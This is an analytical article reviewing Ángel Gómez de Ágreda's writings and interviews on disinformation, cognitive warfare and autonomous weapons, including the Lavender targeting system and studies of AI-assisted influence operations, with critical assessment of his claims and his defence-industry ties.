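# Ángel Gómez de Ágreda's interviews, talks and commentary on AI

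## His career and where he speaks about AI

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda is a Spanish air force colonel, now in the reserve, who writes and speaks in Spanish about artificial intelligence, war and disinformation. In *Mundo Orwell* (Ariel, 2019) he surveyed how digital technology was affecting privacy, work and political freedom, and he has since returned to those subjects in interviews, talks, essays and a second book for the same publisher. He repeatedly argues that people's minds have become a battlefield, that a computer program should not decide whom to kill, and that governments have a better chance of limiting how armies use autonomous weapons than of banning them.

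A few terms come up constantly. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread on purpose to change what people believe or do. Cognitive warfare is hostile action against the way people perceive, reason and decide, rather than against territory or equipment. It has its own term because "disinformation" is too narrow. The Universidad de Navarra's *Guerra cognitiva* (2025), a review of a book by Daniel Iriarte, gives the example of memes that wear down someone's public image. A meme can do that without making any claim that a fact-checker could refute. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so an armed drone flown by a remote pilot does not count. The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It sets duties according to risk and exempts exclusively military systems, so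 it does not cover most of the weapons he talks about.

### From transport aircraft to cyber defence

Ariel outlines his career in its notice for *Un mundo falaz* (2026). He is a military transport pilot and parachutist who moved into cyber defence, strategic analysis and diplomacy. He was head of cooperation at the Joint Cyber Defence Command, which was then responsible for the Spanish forces' operations in cyberspace, and chief geopolitical analyst at the Defence Ministry. He also served as defence attaché, the officer who handles military relations from an embassy, in South Korea and Japan.

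In a February 2020 interview in the Catholic weekly *Alfa y Omega*, republished by the Fundación Pablo VI, he described some of the cyber work. Asked whether Spain was ready for a cyberwar, he said that nobody is ever entirely ready, and that the country had excellent professionals but few of them. He said their job was to train the rest of the armed forces in a new way of using cyber means, to work with and learn from allies and industry, and to do enough research of their own to be reasonably independent. As head of cooperation, he would have been expected to work with allies and companies, which put him close to the defence industry well before he held any commercial post.

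His years in Asia influenced his writing. He wrote the undated chapter on AI in South Korean and Japanese defence for the Ministerio de Defensa's *La inteligencia artificial en la geopolítica y los conflictos*. His 2022 essay *Máquinas imperfectas* draws on a conversation with Youngsun Kwon, a professor at the South Korean technical university KAIST, about what algorithms are for.

He holds a doctorate from the Technical University of Madrid in *ingeniería de organización*, which is close to what English-speaking universities call industrial engineering and management. His doctorate was on the ethics of AI, according to a 2021 profile from the Ateneo, a cultural society. He also has master's degrees in terrorism and in European security and defence policy. He was a founding board member of OdiseIA, a Spanish observatory on the effects of AI, and by early 2020 he sat on the expert committee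 of a standing seminar on the "digital footprint" at the Fundación Pablo VI. In 2022 he signed his essay as a corresponding member of the Academy of Military Sciences and Arts.

This background gives him first-hand knowledge of how ministries and allied forces share, argue over and use technology, and of how an officer thinks about responsibility for an order. That experience supports his claims about what a commander will probably do with a machine's advice. His claims about what machines can do, or will be able to do, need support from elsewhere, because Ariel's biography lists no post in an AI laboratory or in weapons design.

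### The tie to the defence industry

In September 2025 the Foro de Empresas Innovadoras, a Spanish business forum, published a report on military AI, *Situación y tendencias en el uso de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), with an English edition titled *Situation and trends in the use of artificial intelligence* (2025). The list of its working group identifies Gómez de Ágreda as a reserve colonel "y de Europavia Middle East" ("and of Europavia Middle East"), a company, but doesn't include his job title there or a starting date.

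The company's business can only be inferred from that of its Spanish namesake. *EUROPAVIA ESPAÑA*, an undated exhibitor's page from Spain's defence trade fair, FEINDEF, describes a firm, active since 1965, that maintains aeronautical equipment, manages repair and overhaul logistics, and promotes and distributes high-technology systems for other manufacturers. It serves the aeronautics, defence, space and infrastructure markets in Spain and also sells business consultancy. The page does not mention a Middle East company. The obvious guess is that the company does similar work in that region. The Spanish firm is well placed in its sector. Its chief executive, Miguel Ángel Tapia, sits on the governing body of TEDAE, the Spanish defence, aeronautics and space industry association, according to the association's annual report, *Memoria de actividades 2024* (2025).

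None of this is improper, and retired officers in many countries take such posts, but it does bear on how to read him. The working group's eleven members included people from the defence and technology companies GMV, Oesía and Amper, university professors, and an analyst from the Defence Ministry's own research institute. The group's recommendations would suit companies that sell military equipment. The Foro de Empresas Innovadoras wanted AI to have priority in defence research and procurement, faster experiments with it in the armed forces, and much shorter purchasing times. It also wanted a common European framework of rules for military AI, which would bind the same companies. The text is collective, so no single sentence in it can count as his opinion.

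He argued for regulating autonomous weapons rather than banning them in February 2020, more than five years before the forum report that links him to Europavia. *Alfa y Omega* introduced him then simply as an air force colonel, and there is no sign that the company prompted his argument. Readers have more reason to keep the connection in mind when considering his statements from 2025 onwards, but they may easily miss it. Ariel's biography for *Un mundo falaz*, published five months after the forum's report, lists his military and academic record but not Europavia. El Plural's September 2026 interview, *Tres grandes tecnológicas tienen el control absoluto sobre la realidad*, presents him in its subheading as a reserve colonel and expert in geopolitics.

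### Books, talks and interviews, 2019 to 2026

His public statements vary greatly in weight and appear under slightly different names. The military academy writes "Agreda" without the accent, and TED lists him as "Ángel Gómez".

*Mundo Orwell*, subtitled a survival manual for a hyperconnected world, came out on 5 March 2019. Ariel's summary lists the manipulation of news, the concealment of truth, the end of work as people had known it, the erosion of privacy and the danger to individual and collective freedoms. It does not mention AI by name. The book is about the whole digital environment, of which AI is one part.

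The publisher's notice for this first edition is not reliable evidence that he used the term "cognitive warfare" in 2019. It opens with the 75th anniversary of George Orwell's death, which fell in January 2025, and describes the author as in the reserve and a specialist in cognitive warfare. Ariel evidently wrote it for the reissue, *Mundo Orwell*, which came out on 29 October 2025 with the same text. In the interview he gave eleven months after the first edition, he spoke of a war of disinformation and did not use the word "cognitive".

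In October 2019 he gave a talk titled *War Within the People* at TEDxUNebrija, a local event in the TED format. TED's page has a three-sentence description but no transcript. The description presents an invisible conflict whose battlefield has moved "to the world of information", and criticises companies' ownership of our data. The page establishes the date and theme, but organisers usually write such descriptions, so it isn't enough to attribute an argument to him. The theme links the talk to the earlier *Mundo Orwell* and to his interview with *Alfa y Omega* four months later, in which the interviewer asked him to explain that work's idea of an "invisible war".

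That interview, from 6 February 2020, is a much better source because it prints his answers at length. The interviewer, Sandra Várez González, was head of communications at the Fundación Pablo VI, and he sat on the foundation's seminar, so the two were in effect colleagues. She still challenged him, asking why autonomous weapons should be so dangerous if AI could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, which is the main argument of those who defend them. They also discussed social media, Europe's weakness in technology and the prospects for global rules, and the interview already includes short versions of most of the positions he is known for.

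It began with the question of whether AI might cause a third world war. He replied that AI would certainly be both a cause of the next war and a weapon in it. He said it would be a cause because the race to master it, in industry as much as in the military, had become one of the most important competitions in history. He compared the advantage from algorithms, mass data and automation with the arrival of iron weapons thousands of years ago. He also adapted a remark often attributed to Einstein, that the fourth world war would be fought with sticks and stones. He thought the third would already be fought that way once each side had destroyed the other's digital capacity, and said that without the internet we would go back to the caves.

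The last part is exaggeration, and he doesn't explain how both sides would lose everything at once. Armies have since moved towards more digital equipment. In 2025 the Foro de Empresas Innovadoras described a coming "intelligent battlefield" in which millions of sensors make it hard to hide troops and AI helps to choose what to do about them, and called the change unstoppable. But this does not refute his serious point. His prediction is best read as a warning that the more an army depends on networks and data, the more it has to lose when an enemy cuts them off. An officer from a cyber command would be likely to see that early.

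By 2022 he was writing about AI in a more personal way. *Máquinas imperfectas*, which the military academy published that May, opens with him saying that he likes his own imperfections and thinks them necessary. He objects to what he sees as an obsession with perfection, optimisation and enhanced abilities, and defends human fallibility as beautiful, necessary and even strategically important. Kwon, the professor from KAIST, had summed up the purpose of algorithms to him as optimising processes. It is unusual for an officer to praise error, since military training exists largely to reduce it, and the claim needs a stronger defence than a preference for being human. It still matters for his views on weapons, because someone who values the human capacity to err will not judge a machine only by whether it makes fewer mistakes.

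*Un mundo falaz* (roughly "A deceitful world"), one of his most recent statements, appeared on 25 February 2026. Ariel says the book is about the hidden mechanisms that shape how people see the present. It presents subjects related to AI, cognitive manipulation and the struggle for digital, military and economic dominance, as part of a wider story about the rise of Asia and the decline of the classical democracies. Other experts contributed to the book, so a passage from it may not be his own.

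Rubén Sánchez's interview with him in El Plural, a digital newspaper that calls itself progressive, followed on 13 September 2026. The headline quotes Gómez de Ágreda as saying that three big technology companies, which it doesn't name, have "absolute control over reality" and more power than states. According to the subheading, his new book examines how algorithms take away our "cognitive sovereignty", meaning a person's or society's control over how it forms its own judgements. Editors tend to choose the strongest sentence of a conversation for a headline, but the claim is still blunt for a former ministry analyst. Taken literally, it means that three private companies have more power than the state he spent his career serving.

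## Disinformation and cognitive warfare

### From a clash of wills to an invisible war

In *Mundo Orwell*, Gómez de Ágreda wrote that people were already living through an invisible war. When Sandra Várez González asked him in February 2020 what he meant, he said that war is a confrontation of wills and that disinformation can change people's will without violence. Altering someone's will, he argued, therefore "can be considered an act of war". The Fundación Pablo VI reprints his answer.

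Gómez de Ágreda said cognitive warfare takes place inside people more than at any front, in their feelings and their understanding of the world, which is why they don't see it. In his view, people are the victims, as in every war, but are now also the weapon and the battlefield. He added that this kind of war ends up looking the same as peace because the effort never stops. He thought "disinformation" was too narrow a term and preferred "conformación de la realidad" (the shaping of reality).

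The first premise is an old one, and he returned to it later with two co-authors. *Evolución y tendencias del uso de la inteligencia artificial en la guerra* (León, Ramírez and Gómez, 2025) cited Thucydides and Clausewitz for the view that war is about making an opponent act as we wish. But Clausewitz defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do our will. Gómez de Ágreda leaves out force, and without it his conclusion doesn't follow. Every war may be a clash of wills, but so is a wage negotiation or a custody dispute. His cautious wording ("can be considered") leaves room for only some changes of will to be acts of war, but he didn't explain in 2020 how to tell which ones are.

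When Várez González asked him to name the attackers and the victims, Gómez de Ágreda replied that all of us are both, in different degrees. In his account, states and groups that control or buy data do most to shape what people think. Ordinary people join in when they pass on false news, accept disinformation without protest, or value comfort above security and freedom, which he said we do every day. This makes the idea of people as a weapon fairly literal, because someone who forwards a false story in good faith delivers it to friends who trust the sender. But if everyone is on both sides, there is no enemy to deter. Asked for an example of an attempt to destabilise European democracies, Gómez de Ágreda gave none and talked about Europe's weak position in technology.

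### Data, platforms and comfort

He described the mechanism in the same interview. People give away their data as if it weren't an integral part of their "digital self". Social networks and other platforms mediate between the huge amount of information available and our wish for easy, pleasant access to it. We end up seeing reality through their filter, which in his view limits our freedom. Most people don't realise how much control others have over their data, so they feel safer than they are.

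He didn't explain how the data feed the filter, but León and colleagues do in their account of "algorithmic cognitive warfare" in China. Algorithms trained on masses of personal data infer someone's preferences, state of mind and relationships. Recommendation systems on social networks then use that profile to influence the person, and the operators update it as the person changes. León and colleagues add that the Chinese state can use these methods on its own population as well as on enemies abroad. Commercial platforms do something similar to hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers.

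In 2020 he also blamed the segmentation of audiences. He said it had gone so far that they had lost the ability to debate and even a common language, and that just holding a captive audience was a victory. A hostile campaign could then feed each group what it already believed, without needing to convert anyone, and leave the groups unable to settle their disagreements.

Most of this describes a weakness rather than an attack. A company that ranks posts to hold attention may damage public debate without trying to impose a political aim on anyone, and someone who prefers an easy feed to a careful search isn't a combatant. Both make a hostile campaign easier to run, but it would be clearer not to count them as part of the war.

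### Perception, speed and the TELOS essay

His fullest account of how disinformation affects perception is *Un mundo falaz*, an essay for Fundación Telefónica's magazine TELOS that shares its title with the 2026 book. The essay is undated, but its latest references are from 2022, so it was written that year or later. It isn't listed in the contents of issue 122, the magazine's 2023 issue on post-truth.

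Gómez de Ágreda complains that studies of disinformation concentrate on technology and overlook two changes. Storytelling, once a creative craft, has become an industrial and scientific process that draws on what we have learned about ourselves by building machines to think for us. The pace of digital life has also changed how we judge and decide.

Gómez de Ágreda sees everyday messaging as a sign that people have moved from sharing knowledge and opinions to sharing experiences. People used to write that they had arrived and were waiting on the terrace of the bar. Now they send a close-up of the croquettes, which conveys the place and the mood at once and lets the recipient see through the sender's eyes. This shift helps deceivers, because people tend to treat an experience as something they have witnessed rather than as an opinion they can weigh.

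Gómez de Ágreda argues that our devices have become artificial senses. Their sensors come between reality and our idea of it, and we trust what they show us, including the interpretation they add, much as we trust our eyes and ears. The more immersive the picture and the less noticeable the device, the more naturally we will accept what we see. He thought designers were still a long way from invisible interfaces, with Google Glass, Oculus headsets and Microsoft's HoloLens as first prototypes, but he expected them to get there with time and investment. The comparison with the senses is limited, because people can check one news site against another more easily than they can check their own eyesight, and many already distrust what they see online. The danger is greatest where everything arrives through one channel or where checking takes effort.

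Speed makes checking even less likely. Gómez de Ágreda writes that we have come to care only about reaching a decision and not about the reasoning that leads to it, unlike diners at a teppanyaki restaurant, for whom watching the chef cook is as much a part of the pleasure as eating. He argues that we feel free because we have more data, although we neither gathered nor analysed them, and he extends the point to people who fire automated weapons. He advises asking at least once a day which data are missing. Disinformation often works by saturation, and he compares it to polystyrene packing, which fills the space until nothing fits except what leads us to somebody else's conclusion.

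The claim about the brain is weaker. Gómez de Ágreda writes that people have probably never studied the human brain as much as they have since they began trying to replicate it with AI, and that much is already known about which message to send and in what dose. But a campaign can find out what works without any theory of the brain. In Russian practice, as León and colleagues describe it, operators divide a target population into groups, fit the message to each one and measure the reaction, which is an industrial process in Gómez de Ágreda's sense.

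Gómez de Ágreda says in the essay that his recent professional experience has taught him that disinformation is very specific to each culture, and that cultures foreign to our own are very difficult to disinform. This conflicts with the rest of the essay, and he promises to develop the point but hardly does. It deserves more discussion because it limits what a foreign state can do from outside. If he is right, the people best placed to mislead a society belong to it, and a foreign campaign needs either local helpers or a local dispute to join.

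### Where persuasion becomes war

*Desinformación y defensa* (Aguado, de Haro de San Mateo and colleagues, 2024), a collection by media scholars and military experts that Gómez de Ágreda co-edited, treats disinformation as a strategic process used by states and allied organisations. According to the cover text, the aim is to distort how a society sees things and make it harder for that society to take decisions that suit its own security and interests, and these actions are difficult to attribute to anyone. This definition excludes most advertising, diplomacy and election campaigns, although they also try to change what people want.

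The 2025 paper discusses definitions in more detail. Gómez de Ágreda wrote it with Gonzalo León, an emeritus professor at the Technical University of Madrid, and David Ramírez, an analyst at the Defence Ministry's Spanish Institute for Strategic Studies, so its claims belong to all three. It accompanied the Foro de Empresas Innovadoras' report on military AI. The paper's title page lists Gómez de Ágreda as director of Europavia Middle East, a job title missing from the report's list of members.

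León and colleagues borrow a three-level scale. A hybrid threat is intimidation, such as a nuclear power's hints about its arsenal. In a hybrid conflict, the parties avoid open armed force and exploit each other's economic, political, technological and diplomatic weaknesses. Hybrid war begins when a country openly uses armed force alongside other means of coercion. On this scale, a disinformation campaign without any shooting is at most part of a hybrid conflict, so the invisible war of 2020 wouldn't count as a war.

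They start from NATO's definition of cognitive warfare, which covers activities that influence, protect or disrupt people's thinking, in step with other instruments of power, to gain an advantage over an adversary. In their view, it is the specialised part of hybrid action that handles information for military ends, with its own strategies, budget, organisation and tools. Military ends would be a usable criterion, since it would exclude a soft-drink company's advertising. But they also extend cognitive warfare to every level of their scale, including what they call situations of "peace", which blurs the line again by including what most people would call politics. They write that in March 2025, when the United States moved closer to Russia's position on Ukraine, cognitive warfare spread to the narratives of former allies, and the EU now had to build a narrative to convince its own population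 of the need to act with determination in support of Ukraine.

The same paper gives a good reason for using the term sparingly. A government needs some threshold for deciding that it is under hybrid attack. If the threshold is too high, it will miss attacks, and if it is too low, it will count every event as hybrid war and swamp the people who have to respond. The 2020 argument sets the threshold about as low as possible, since any alteration of our will might qualify.

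Gómez de Ágreda never offers a single test, but these texts contain the parts of one: a foreign state or its agents, a concealed identity, and an intention to damage the target's ability to decide. Advertisements and domestic party campaigns fail the first part, and an ambassador who argues openly for a rival country's interests fails the second. The Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger meets all three. León and colleagues describe how its operators buy web addresses that resemble those of well-known news organisations, copy their design, publish forged articles and use bot-like accounts to spread them. León and colleagues also take a more extreme case from the researcher Bernard Claverie, in which members of parliament stuck in a voting session receive personalised text messages about their relatives, intended only to stop them thinking clearly for an hour and not to persuade them of anything.

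A clear boundary matters because the three authors want the state to act on it. They recommend more specialists and AI tools for Spain's military cyber command, stronger capabilities for military intelligence, and legal changes to equip the police, the media and public bodies against disinformation. They would also require news media to use verification tools. Such powers are much easier to justify against a forged newspaper run from abroad than against a citizen who is mistaken. Some of the proposals would bring work to technology suppliers, who would therefore benefit from a broad definition of the threat.

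### How much the campaigns achieve

In the 2025 paper, León and colleagues write that although various reports stress the importance of disinformation campaigns, their own subjective assessment is that the effect on the Spanish population has been very small, as it has been in other countries on several occasions. They partly credit the Spanish and EU units that counter foreign interference, and they note that the technology used so far has been fairly basic. They also warn that boasts of great success are part of the disinformation, because those who run the campaigns want people to believe in their power.

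They don't always follow their own warning. Elsewhere they quote Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, who boasted in 2022 that Russia had interfered in Western elections and would continue, and they call this a clear declaration of intent. The boast may show intent, but it isn't evidence that the interference worked. They also quote a writer who calls Russia's cognitive warfare cheap and highly effective. Their figures on Doppelgänger measure the campaign's activity, not how many voters changed their minds. Before the German election of February 2025, the non-profit CeMAS identified 630 German-language posts on X that fitted the campaign's pattern over about a month.

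According to the paper, military leaders think of the combat value of troops as their capability multiplied by the square of their motivation. Halving motivation therefore cuts combat value to a quarter, whereas losing half the equipment only halves it. Cognitive warfare mainly attacks motivation, so by this formula it would be very valuable. But the square is a rule of thumb, and the paper acknowledges that the effect of long campaigns on morale is hard to estimate.

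They expect AI to make a difference through automatically produced, personalised multimedia messages and "empathetic" bots. Experiments with chatbots support the general forecast more than the emphasis on personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and found that the models shifted their opinions. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it how to argue, increased the effect much more than tailoring its messages to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This adds to concerns about disinformation, but the participants had agreed to hold a conversation, and a covert campaign has to win people's attention first.

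Covert campaigns that use AI don't always reach many people. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts behind influence operations. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, published in May 2024, the company described five, including Doppelgänger, whose operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments in several European languages and to translate and edit articles. It found no sign that using its services had meaningfully increased the reach of any of the five. In August 2024 it banned accounts behind Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments, some of them about the American presidential election. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI traced got few or no likes, shares or comments. These findings come from OpenAI, which has an interest in reporting little harm.

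These results are consistent with Gómez de Ágreda's remark that a foreign culture is difficult to deceive, but they don't prove it, because a new account with no followers would struggle anywhere. These cases and the Spanish assessment are good evidence that hostile states keep trying to influence other countries, but much weaker evidence that they change what whole populations want.

### Three companies and the power of states

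In 2026 Gómez de Ágreda emphasized the companies that own the channels. Ariel's summary of his book *Un mundo falaz* describes the great contest of the age as one between freedom of expression and control of data, and concludes that it now matters who defines the truth, not only who holds power. That September he made a much stronger version of this claim, telling El Plural that three technology companies have more power than states and "absolute control over reality".

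A company can, in a sense, have power over a state. León and colleagues point to Starlink, the satellite internet service that both civilians and soldiers use in Ukraine, and ask whether something so important in a war should depend on the will of one person or company. This dependence is real, but it concerns one service. In China, at least, the state has more power than companies do. León and colleagues describe how Chinese law lets the state gather and exploit personal data on a vast scale, with little separation between civilian and military uses.

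The claim that three companies have "absolute control over reality" is harder to defend. Platforms decide much of what people see, which gives them a more constant influence than any foreign campaign, and the small effect of Russian disinformation in Spain doesn't disprove that. But people can still doubt what they are shown, compare it with something else or stop looking. His own account in 2020 depended on their having a choice, since he complained that users choose comfort over freedom and hoped that a public more aware of the value of its data would put pressure on companies and governments. There would also be little point in writing a book to warn people about the companies' control if it were absolute.

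## Autonomous weapons and human decisions in war

### More than 130 systems

In the February 2020 interview, Sandra Várez González asked Gómez de Ágreda whether armies were already using autonomous weapons, and how these differed from the drone that had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani the month before. He said that more than 130 such systems were in operation, including air defences against missiles, and that they were not like the terminators in films. In the transcript that the Fundación Pablo VI reprints, he added that an autonomous weapon, unlike a piloted drone, can keep working when the guidance signal is degraded or when its users send no signal in order to stay hidden.

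He gave no source for the number, but it matches a count in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Among 381 military systems, they found 154 in which software helps with at least part of the targeting, from spotting a target to attacking it. Leaving out 23 unarmed systems and one of unknown status gives 130 weapons. Only 49 of those could attack without a human operator's direct involvement. Another 50 found or tracked targets for a person who then decided whether to fire, and the researchers could not classify the other 31 from the available sources.

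Only those 49 clearly count as autonomous weapons, so his figure should have been closer to 50. "In operation" was also too strong, because the dataset includes systems still under development. But the dataset is only a sample and leaves out most guided munitions, such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, so the true total may have been higher. He was right about the type of weapon. Most of the 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles under human supervision, and fired on their own only when a person would have been too slow.

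Stricter definitions would exclude many of these defences. FUHEM's *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas* calls a weapon automated if the operator has a limited time to stop it, and autonomous if the operator cannot stop it. NATO's definition, as the Spanish Navy's review Armada (2026) quotes it, includes a "potentially unpredictable" course of action, whereas a ship's gun that fires at anything with the speed and radar profile of a missile is supposed to be predictable.

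The count is also nine years old, and air defence systems are no longer representative of the field. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Stop Killer Robots, 2022) reports that nearly every country able to develop its own weapons on any scale was adding autonomous functions to them. The magazine La Marea reports that the use of lethal autonomous weapons has risen sharply in Ukraine and Gaza, and that in August 2023 the Pentagon's Kathleen Hicks announced a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

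### The landmine comparison

Gómez de Ágreda said in 2020 that anyone who programs a weapon for a mission should accept responsibility for the consequences, including unforeseen ones. He mentioned a comparison others had drawn with anti-personnel mines. A mine laid for a precise purpose can explode years later with effects nobody wanted, and the person who laid it is still responsible, even though they have gone and the war may be over.

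In *Más que robots asesinos* (2024), an article for a Chilean military journal, he later concluded from this that designers must limit where, for how long or for what task such a weapon can operate, so that it can't stay active after the conflict or the job has ended. He acknowledged that most mines are automatic rather than autonomous, because they always react to the same stimulus in the same way.

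The comparison to landmines fits loitering munitions better than air defences. Loitering munitions are drones or missiles that stay over an area until a target appears. In *Tecnología y guerra*, which the Universidad de Navarra published in January 2024, Gómez de Ágreda describes how they blinded Armenian anti-aircraft batteries in Nagorno-Karabakh by attacking the radars, a job that once put the crews of very expensive aircraft at risk. He writes that after launch, the only human role left may be that of victim. He calls these weapons potential landmines, limited in time but much less so in space. Fuel already limits how long they can fly, but limiting the area they cover requires a rule.

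He says armies want autonomous weapons partly because enemies jam radio links, which also complicates his forecast of a third world war fought with sticks and stones. An army that expects to lose its links has a reason to build more of the decision-making into the weapon, so a war against networks could lead to more autonomy long before it reduced armies to sticks and stones.

### Precision and dignity

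Gómez de Ágreda replied that Várez González's objection about precision was the manufacturers' main argument. The argument is that machines are more accurate and don't suffer from stress or tiredness, so they should be better at telling one target from another. The trade press still makes a similar case. Shephard's *Why is the defence market "exploding exponentially" for autonomous targeting capabilities?* credits the technology with faster and more accurate attacks and better protection for personnel.

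Gómez de Ágreda pointed out that the argument assumes very advanced AI, but he was willing to grant that assumption. Even then, he said, fixing the result in advance takes away people's dignity, and it doesn't seem ethical to let a computer program without feelings or empathy decide whether to kill.

He was wise not to base his objection on machines being bad at identifying targets, though in 2017 they were. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe software that compared sensor data with a library of stored signatures and mostly recognised large objects such as tanks and aircraft. Robotic sentry guns could detect a person but couldn't tell a soldier from a civilian. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, and each improvement would have weakened an objection based on its failures.

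The manufacturers do have a point about stress. A photograph in *Tecnología y guerra* shows the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes at their radar screens. In July 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. People with feelings and empathy made that decision because they believed a fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's own combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing.

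The argument that a program takes away human dignity works better for the people doing the killing than for their victims. A shell fired at a map reference doesn't give its victims any individual consideration either, and the feelings that a soldier has and a program lacks include hatred and the wish for revenge. In his TELOS essay, Gómez de Ágreda bases human dignity on the freedom to choose and to take responsibility for the choice. An army that lets software choose its victims might kill fewer people by mistake, but none of its members would have chosen whom to kill.

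In *Máquinas imperfectas* (2022), Gómez de Ágreda accepts extra deaths to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. He writes that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers and that on logic alone they would already be on the roads. But he says any conscience is repelled by a machine deciding over life and death, and that we would rather have more casualties, though he doesn't say how many, as long as human action or inaction caused them.

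This describes what people want less well than it once did. Waymo now runs commercial driverless taxis in several American cities and says they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and many people have come to accept them. But his argument about weapons doesn't depend on the comparison with cars. A traffic death is an accident that everyone was trying to avoid, while a weapon is meant to kill the person it hits, so someone can reasonably accept a machine's judgement in a car and refuse it in a weapon.

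### Why he defends human error

In the same essay, he defends fallibility. Freedom, he argues, means choosing among several options while knowing what each involves, whereas always taking the best option that the data support is science. He wants to find alternatives to war rather than become more efficient at it. He accepts that machines should help to win wars that people have judged unavoidable, but he doesn't want people to fight wars that machines "think" are efficient. In his view, we are human because we can make moral decisions that go beyond what reason dictates, and perhaps also because we can ask for forgiveness and forgive.

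This freedom would protect an officer who holds fire on a lawful target because something about it seems wrong, which is a mistake by the standard of an optimising program. It would also protect an officer who fires in anger, so discretion deserves protection rather than error itself, and that discretion needs to be governed by rules and courts. The essay also wrongly predicts that machines will never accept error and will therefore stop evolving. Training a model consists largely of measuring its errors and adjusting it to reduce them.

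Gómez de Ágreda did strengthen the part of his argument that relies on dignity. In 2020 he had partly undermined it by noting that the Second Lateran Council used dignity to prohibit crossbows in the 12th century, obviously without result. In 2022 he rejected the parallel, writing that today's debate is about whether humans keep the ability to take their own decisions, not about favouring one kind of soldier or one people over another.

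The TELOS essay, from 2022 or later, also refers to "our inability to create a machine that reasons like us", or our impatience to create one. That claim is now dated. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has advanced further in mathematics since. One can still say that these models don't reason *like us*, but that difference supports very few conclusions.

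His argument from dignity doesn't depend on machines being unable to reason like humans. He writes in the same essay that if machines ever replicate human reasoning, this will only show that reasoning isn't what distinguishes humans. Even if a machine reasoned flawlessly and picked every target correctly, no person would have made the choice. His 2024 description of algorithms as statistical machines that "regurgitate" the most likely result, without logical reasoning, is much easier to challenge given what AI has done since.

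### From the weapon to the decision

In the TELOS essay, Gómez de Ágreda writes that the question today is less how much autonomy to give machines than how much to reserve for humans. He says we feel powerful because we pull the trigger of a "killer robot" and so keep the responsibility for acts we had no part in working out. He calls these the definitions of a slave and a scapegoat. A person at the end of an automated process can easily be both, carrying out somebody else's decision and taking the blame for it.

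In *Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems* (2020), Gómez de Ágreda compared military and civilian codes of ethics and concluded that people keep their agency and moral responsibility if they understand how the algorithms work and retain enough control over them. His doctoral thesis, *Ética del ecosistema híbrido cognitivo entre el espacio físico y el ciberespacio* (2021), treats autonomous weapons as the most extreme application of AI, but adds that software which manipulates perceptions and emotions also threatens freedom.

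*Tecnología y guerra* argues that technology is changing the setting of destruction and death more than their physical form. The small drones over Ukraine are mostly unsophisticated versions of aircraft that have long existed, and the real novelty is in their electronics. Each advance meets a countermeasure, so war becomes far more complex without becoming more effective. Gómez de Ágreda's example of the new setting is the American attack on the Syrian air base at Shayrat in April 2017. The United States fired 59 missiles costing $1.4 million each, about $83 million in all, at a base of no great value whose occupants had had time to leave, because the purpose was to send a message.

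The claim about effectiveness is doubtful, at least in the short run, because the Armenian batteries that lost their radars to drones had no countermeasure when they needed one. But the idea of a changed setting leads to Gómez de Ágreda's main concern. If AI most affects what soldiers and commanders perceive, it can shape a decision to kill long before anyone fires.

In *Más que robots asesinos*, Gómez de Ágreda writes that what matters is how much autonomy the human keeps. Killer robots attract attention because they are lethal, he notes, but every soldier knows that war is lethal. Armies have for decades used fire-and-forget missiles, which replace a manual skill by steering themselves but can't change their target or call off the attack. Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend actions to a commander. The commander formally keeps the decision, but the system takes over a mental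 skill with a heavy ethical and legal component.

Commanders have good reasons to want such software. Pérez Martínez (2026) points out in *Agentes inteligentes y escribas de Inteligencia Artificial* that sensors, command systems, cyberspace and open sources now produce more data than people can process. A commander who refuses the software still has to decide, using only the information the staff had time to read.

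Gómez de Ágreda's main example is Lavender, the system that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. Relying on press reports, he stresses that a human operator always decided whether to attack, whom, when and with what. But the system had already done the analysis behind those decisions, and pressure of time and numbers often left the operator only seconds to confirm them. In the system's analysis, the best time to strike a target was when he was at home with his family. This reduced the risk of hitting the wrong man but greatly increased the risk to the target's family.

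This is a better reply to the manufacturers than the argument about dignity. Identifying targets more accurately may save civilians, but only if somebody uses the accuracy for that purpose. It can also lead to more civilian deaths, because the toll depends on what users set the system to optimise and how many other deaths they will accept.

### An officer with seconds to approve

In a hypothetical case, a system recommends 100 people as targets and is right about 90 of them. An officer has 15 seconds to review each person and sees a name, a location and a score, all supplied by the system. The officer can't tell the ten mistakes from the rest in that time, so rejecting a recommendation can change who dies but doesn't reflect the officer's judgement. If the officer approves everything, ten people are attacked by mistake. Rejecting one recommendation in ten at random still leaves nine mistakes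 on average.

Suppose that with ten minutes and an independent source for each entry, the officer would catch seven of the ten mistakes. Reviewing the whole list would then take nearly 17 hours instead of 25 minutes. Whoever set the 25-minute deadline has therefore largely determined, before the review begins, whether the officer will catch those mistakes.

The officer is also under pressure to agree. Gómez de Ágreda compares the position with that of a judge whose software has examined a mass of similar rulings before advising on a prisoner's release. The breadth of that analysis reassures the judge that nothing important is missing, but also makes the advice hard to contradict. He writes in *Tecnología y guerra* that people already prefer to avoid responsibility, and that going against a recommendation means actively taking on more of it. An officer can blame the system after approving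 a bad target, but has nobody else to blame after rejecting a target that later kills soldiers.

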